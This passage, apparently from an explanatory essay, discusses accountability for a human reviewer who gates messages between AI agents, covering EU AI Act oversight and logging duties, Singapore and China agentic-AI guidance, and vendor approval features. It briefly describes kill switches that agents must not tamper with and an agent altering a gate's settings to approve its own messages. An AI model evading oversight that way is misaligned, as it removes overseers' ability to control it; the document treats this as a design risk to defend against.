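The best argument for keeping a named reviewer is that people then have someone to question. A committee can ask the officer why the word changed and compare the answer with the log. If the gate were an automatic filter, the committee might get only a score, and each manager could blame someone else. A reviewer who expects to be questioned may also take more care.

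This argument supports asking the officer for an explanation, but not making the officer bear the blame or the cost. Much of the dispute seems to come from treating these as the same thing. The officer is the right person to explain what happened at 16:20, but can't explain why the council had one reviewer for so many messages. A named manager should have to explain that, which is close to what Green wants. Green's evidence is still a serious problem for any council that offers the reviewer's name as proof that its reports are accurate.

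Accident investigators can help divide responsibility with a substitution test, in which they ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. With a good log, the council can try this by showing ten trained colleagues the same screen, with the same number of messages waiting and the same few seconds to decide on the critic's question. If eight block it, replacing the officer won't help much, but if only one does, the officer's own judgement is a more likely cause. The colleagues may be more careful than usual because they know it is a test, so the result would probably understate how often people make the mistake.

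### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or credit decisions, so a report on buses would probably fall outside it even if the council were in the EU. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires designers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do the following:

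| Under Article 14, the overseer can | Equivalent at a gate |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Know which kinds of table the researcher misreads |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Know that approvals become easier with repetition |
| Interpret the output correctly | Open the source behind a figure |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Block or edit a message, or rewind |
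| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Pause every agent at a checkpoint |

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each output before anyone uses it. A reviewer who monitors a running system and can stop it could be enough. The wording on over-reliance is rather weak, since people who know about the tendency can still give in to it when tired.

The closest thing to a gate is a special rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. The organisation using the system can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The log for these systems must identify the people who checked the result, according to the Act's rules on records as reproduced in *Article 12* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems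 in general to log events automatically throughout their life, but this general requirement doesn't spell out the details of human review needed for message 14.

The Act places these duties on organisations. The company that supplies the system must make oversight possible. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support matters for the argument about blame, because a reviewer whose queue is too long to review properly hardly has enough of it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisation chart does not prove compliance. It calls for a named reviewer, the decisions that person may take, what triggers an intervention, whom the reviewer turns to next, and a record of what happened.

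According to the same IAPP article, organisations must keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months. Six months would be far too short for the bus report, because the council finds out about the missing saving after two years and, according to the report, the extra cost would be recovered in four. It would make sense to keep the log for as long as people rely on the decision it supports.

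None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many such systems, but the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, sets later dates. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

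### Where governments want approval points

Recent government guidance on agents is more specific about when a person should step in. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, asks organisations to define when an agent needs human approval and lists four kinds of trigger: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by users. China's *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0* asks for circuit breakers and one-click control over highly autonomous operations. The Singapore authority adds, in a case study on OpenClaw, that a kill switch must run where the agent can't tamper with it. A reviewer's gate needs the same protection, since an agent that could change the gate's settings could approve its own messages.

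Companies have built similar approval points into their products. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an agent that asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, needs a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some risky tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for approval or hand back control so the person can change the details. LangChain's software lets a person approve, edit or reject individual tool calls under rules the developer sets.

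Almost all of this concerns actions. Message 14 was one sentence from one agent to two others, and it wouldn't have met the triggers for high stakes, irreversibility or odd behaviour. The fourth trigger in Singapore's list is the useful one for a dialogue gate, because the council can set its own limit. It could require a second person's approval whenever a reviewer changes a figure or the words that define what a figure measures. In the bus report, a colleague would then have seen the officer's edit before the drafter read it.
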